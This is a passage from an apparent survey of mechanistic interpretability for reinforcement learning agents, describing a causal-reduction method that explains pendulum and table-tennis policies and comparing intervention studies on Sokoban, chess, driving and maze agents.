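Researchers can also build a causal abstraction of an agent's behaviour without changing anything in its network. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random shift to each action before the environment receives it, and record how the total reward changes. Their low-level model consists of the states, actions and rewards of an episode. The high-level model has just two variables, a cause $Z$ and the total reward $Y$:

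$$Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}$$

The method learns $Z$ instead of requiring it to be specified in advance. It learns one map that computes $Z$ from the states and actions, and another that translates shifts in the actions into shifts in $Z$. It chooses these maps so that both models respond to the shifts as similarly as possible. This is an approximate version of the exact transformation described earlier. For a certain class of models, an exact solution, if one exists, is provably unique apart from the scale and zero point of $Z$.

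The method revealed a flaw in an agent that had to swing a pendulum upright. The task is symmetrical, but the agent earned more reward swinging clockwise than anticlockwise. A second agent let the pendulum tip over near the top, and the learned model indicated that a more negative torque there would help. In a simulation of robot table tennis, low rewards were associated with swinging the arm forward too early. The method also indicated that balls bouncing close to the net were harder to return, which matched the pattern of 400 misses. The shifts applied only to actions, so the finding about bounces is less directly causal than the one about torque.

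These results can support an explanation such as "It scored badly because it applied too little negative torque at the top", but they don't show why the network produced that torque. The two lava networks from earlier, for example, take the same action on every input. Shifting their actions would therefore have the same consequences for both, and the method would learn the same model, even though only one of them has a single unit for predicted death. Kekić and colleagues explain why the agent succeeds or fails in its environment, while interchange interventions explain how it arrives at its actions.

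### Which tests are still missing

We searched arXiv and found no study that reports an IIA for the decisions of a Dreamer- or MuZero-type agent. The recurrent world-model studies described earlier measured predictions instead of choices. The work on DRC agents did measure actions, but it used added vectors and direct edits rather than interchange interventions. Neither group ran the full test that we applied to the lava networks.

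The closest test on a trained agent is the earlier one on robot controllers, but it concerned a target location rather than a prediction about the future.

The table compares the studies in this section, and those on the robot controllers and the cheese-seeking maze agent, by the standards we used for the lava agent. "Predicts the new action" means the researchers stated which action or route should follow the intervention and checked whether it did.

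| Study | What the researchers changed | Copied from another run | Predicts the new action | Tests a rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | planned directions, by adding vectors | no | yes | no |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), Sokoban | planned directions, by setting probe scores | no | yes | no |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), Sokoban | path channels | no | yes | yes, in one level |
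| Jenner and colleagues, chess | activations for single squares | yes | no | partly, by choosing positions that a weaker network fails |
| *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, chess | single squares, and preference for safe play | yes for squares, no for safe play | yes for safe play | yes, failed look-ahead against a late override |
| Kshirsagar, chess | latent thoughts | no | no, scores mainly legality | yes, content against mere presence |
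| Lin and colleagues, driving | written reasoning | no | no, scores correct commands | partly, by inverting only the direction words |
| Kekić and colleagues, pendulum and table tennis | actions, outside the network | no | no, predicts total reward | no |
| Robot controllers | signals to the movement part | yes | yes, as a shift in the arm's path | yes |
| Maze agent | channels that track the cheese | yes | no | no |
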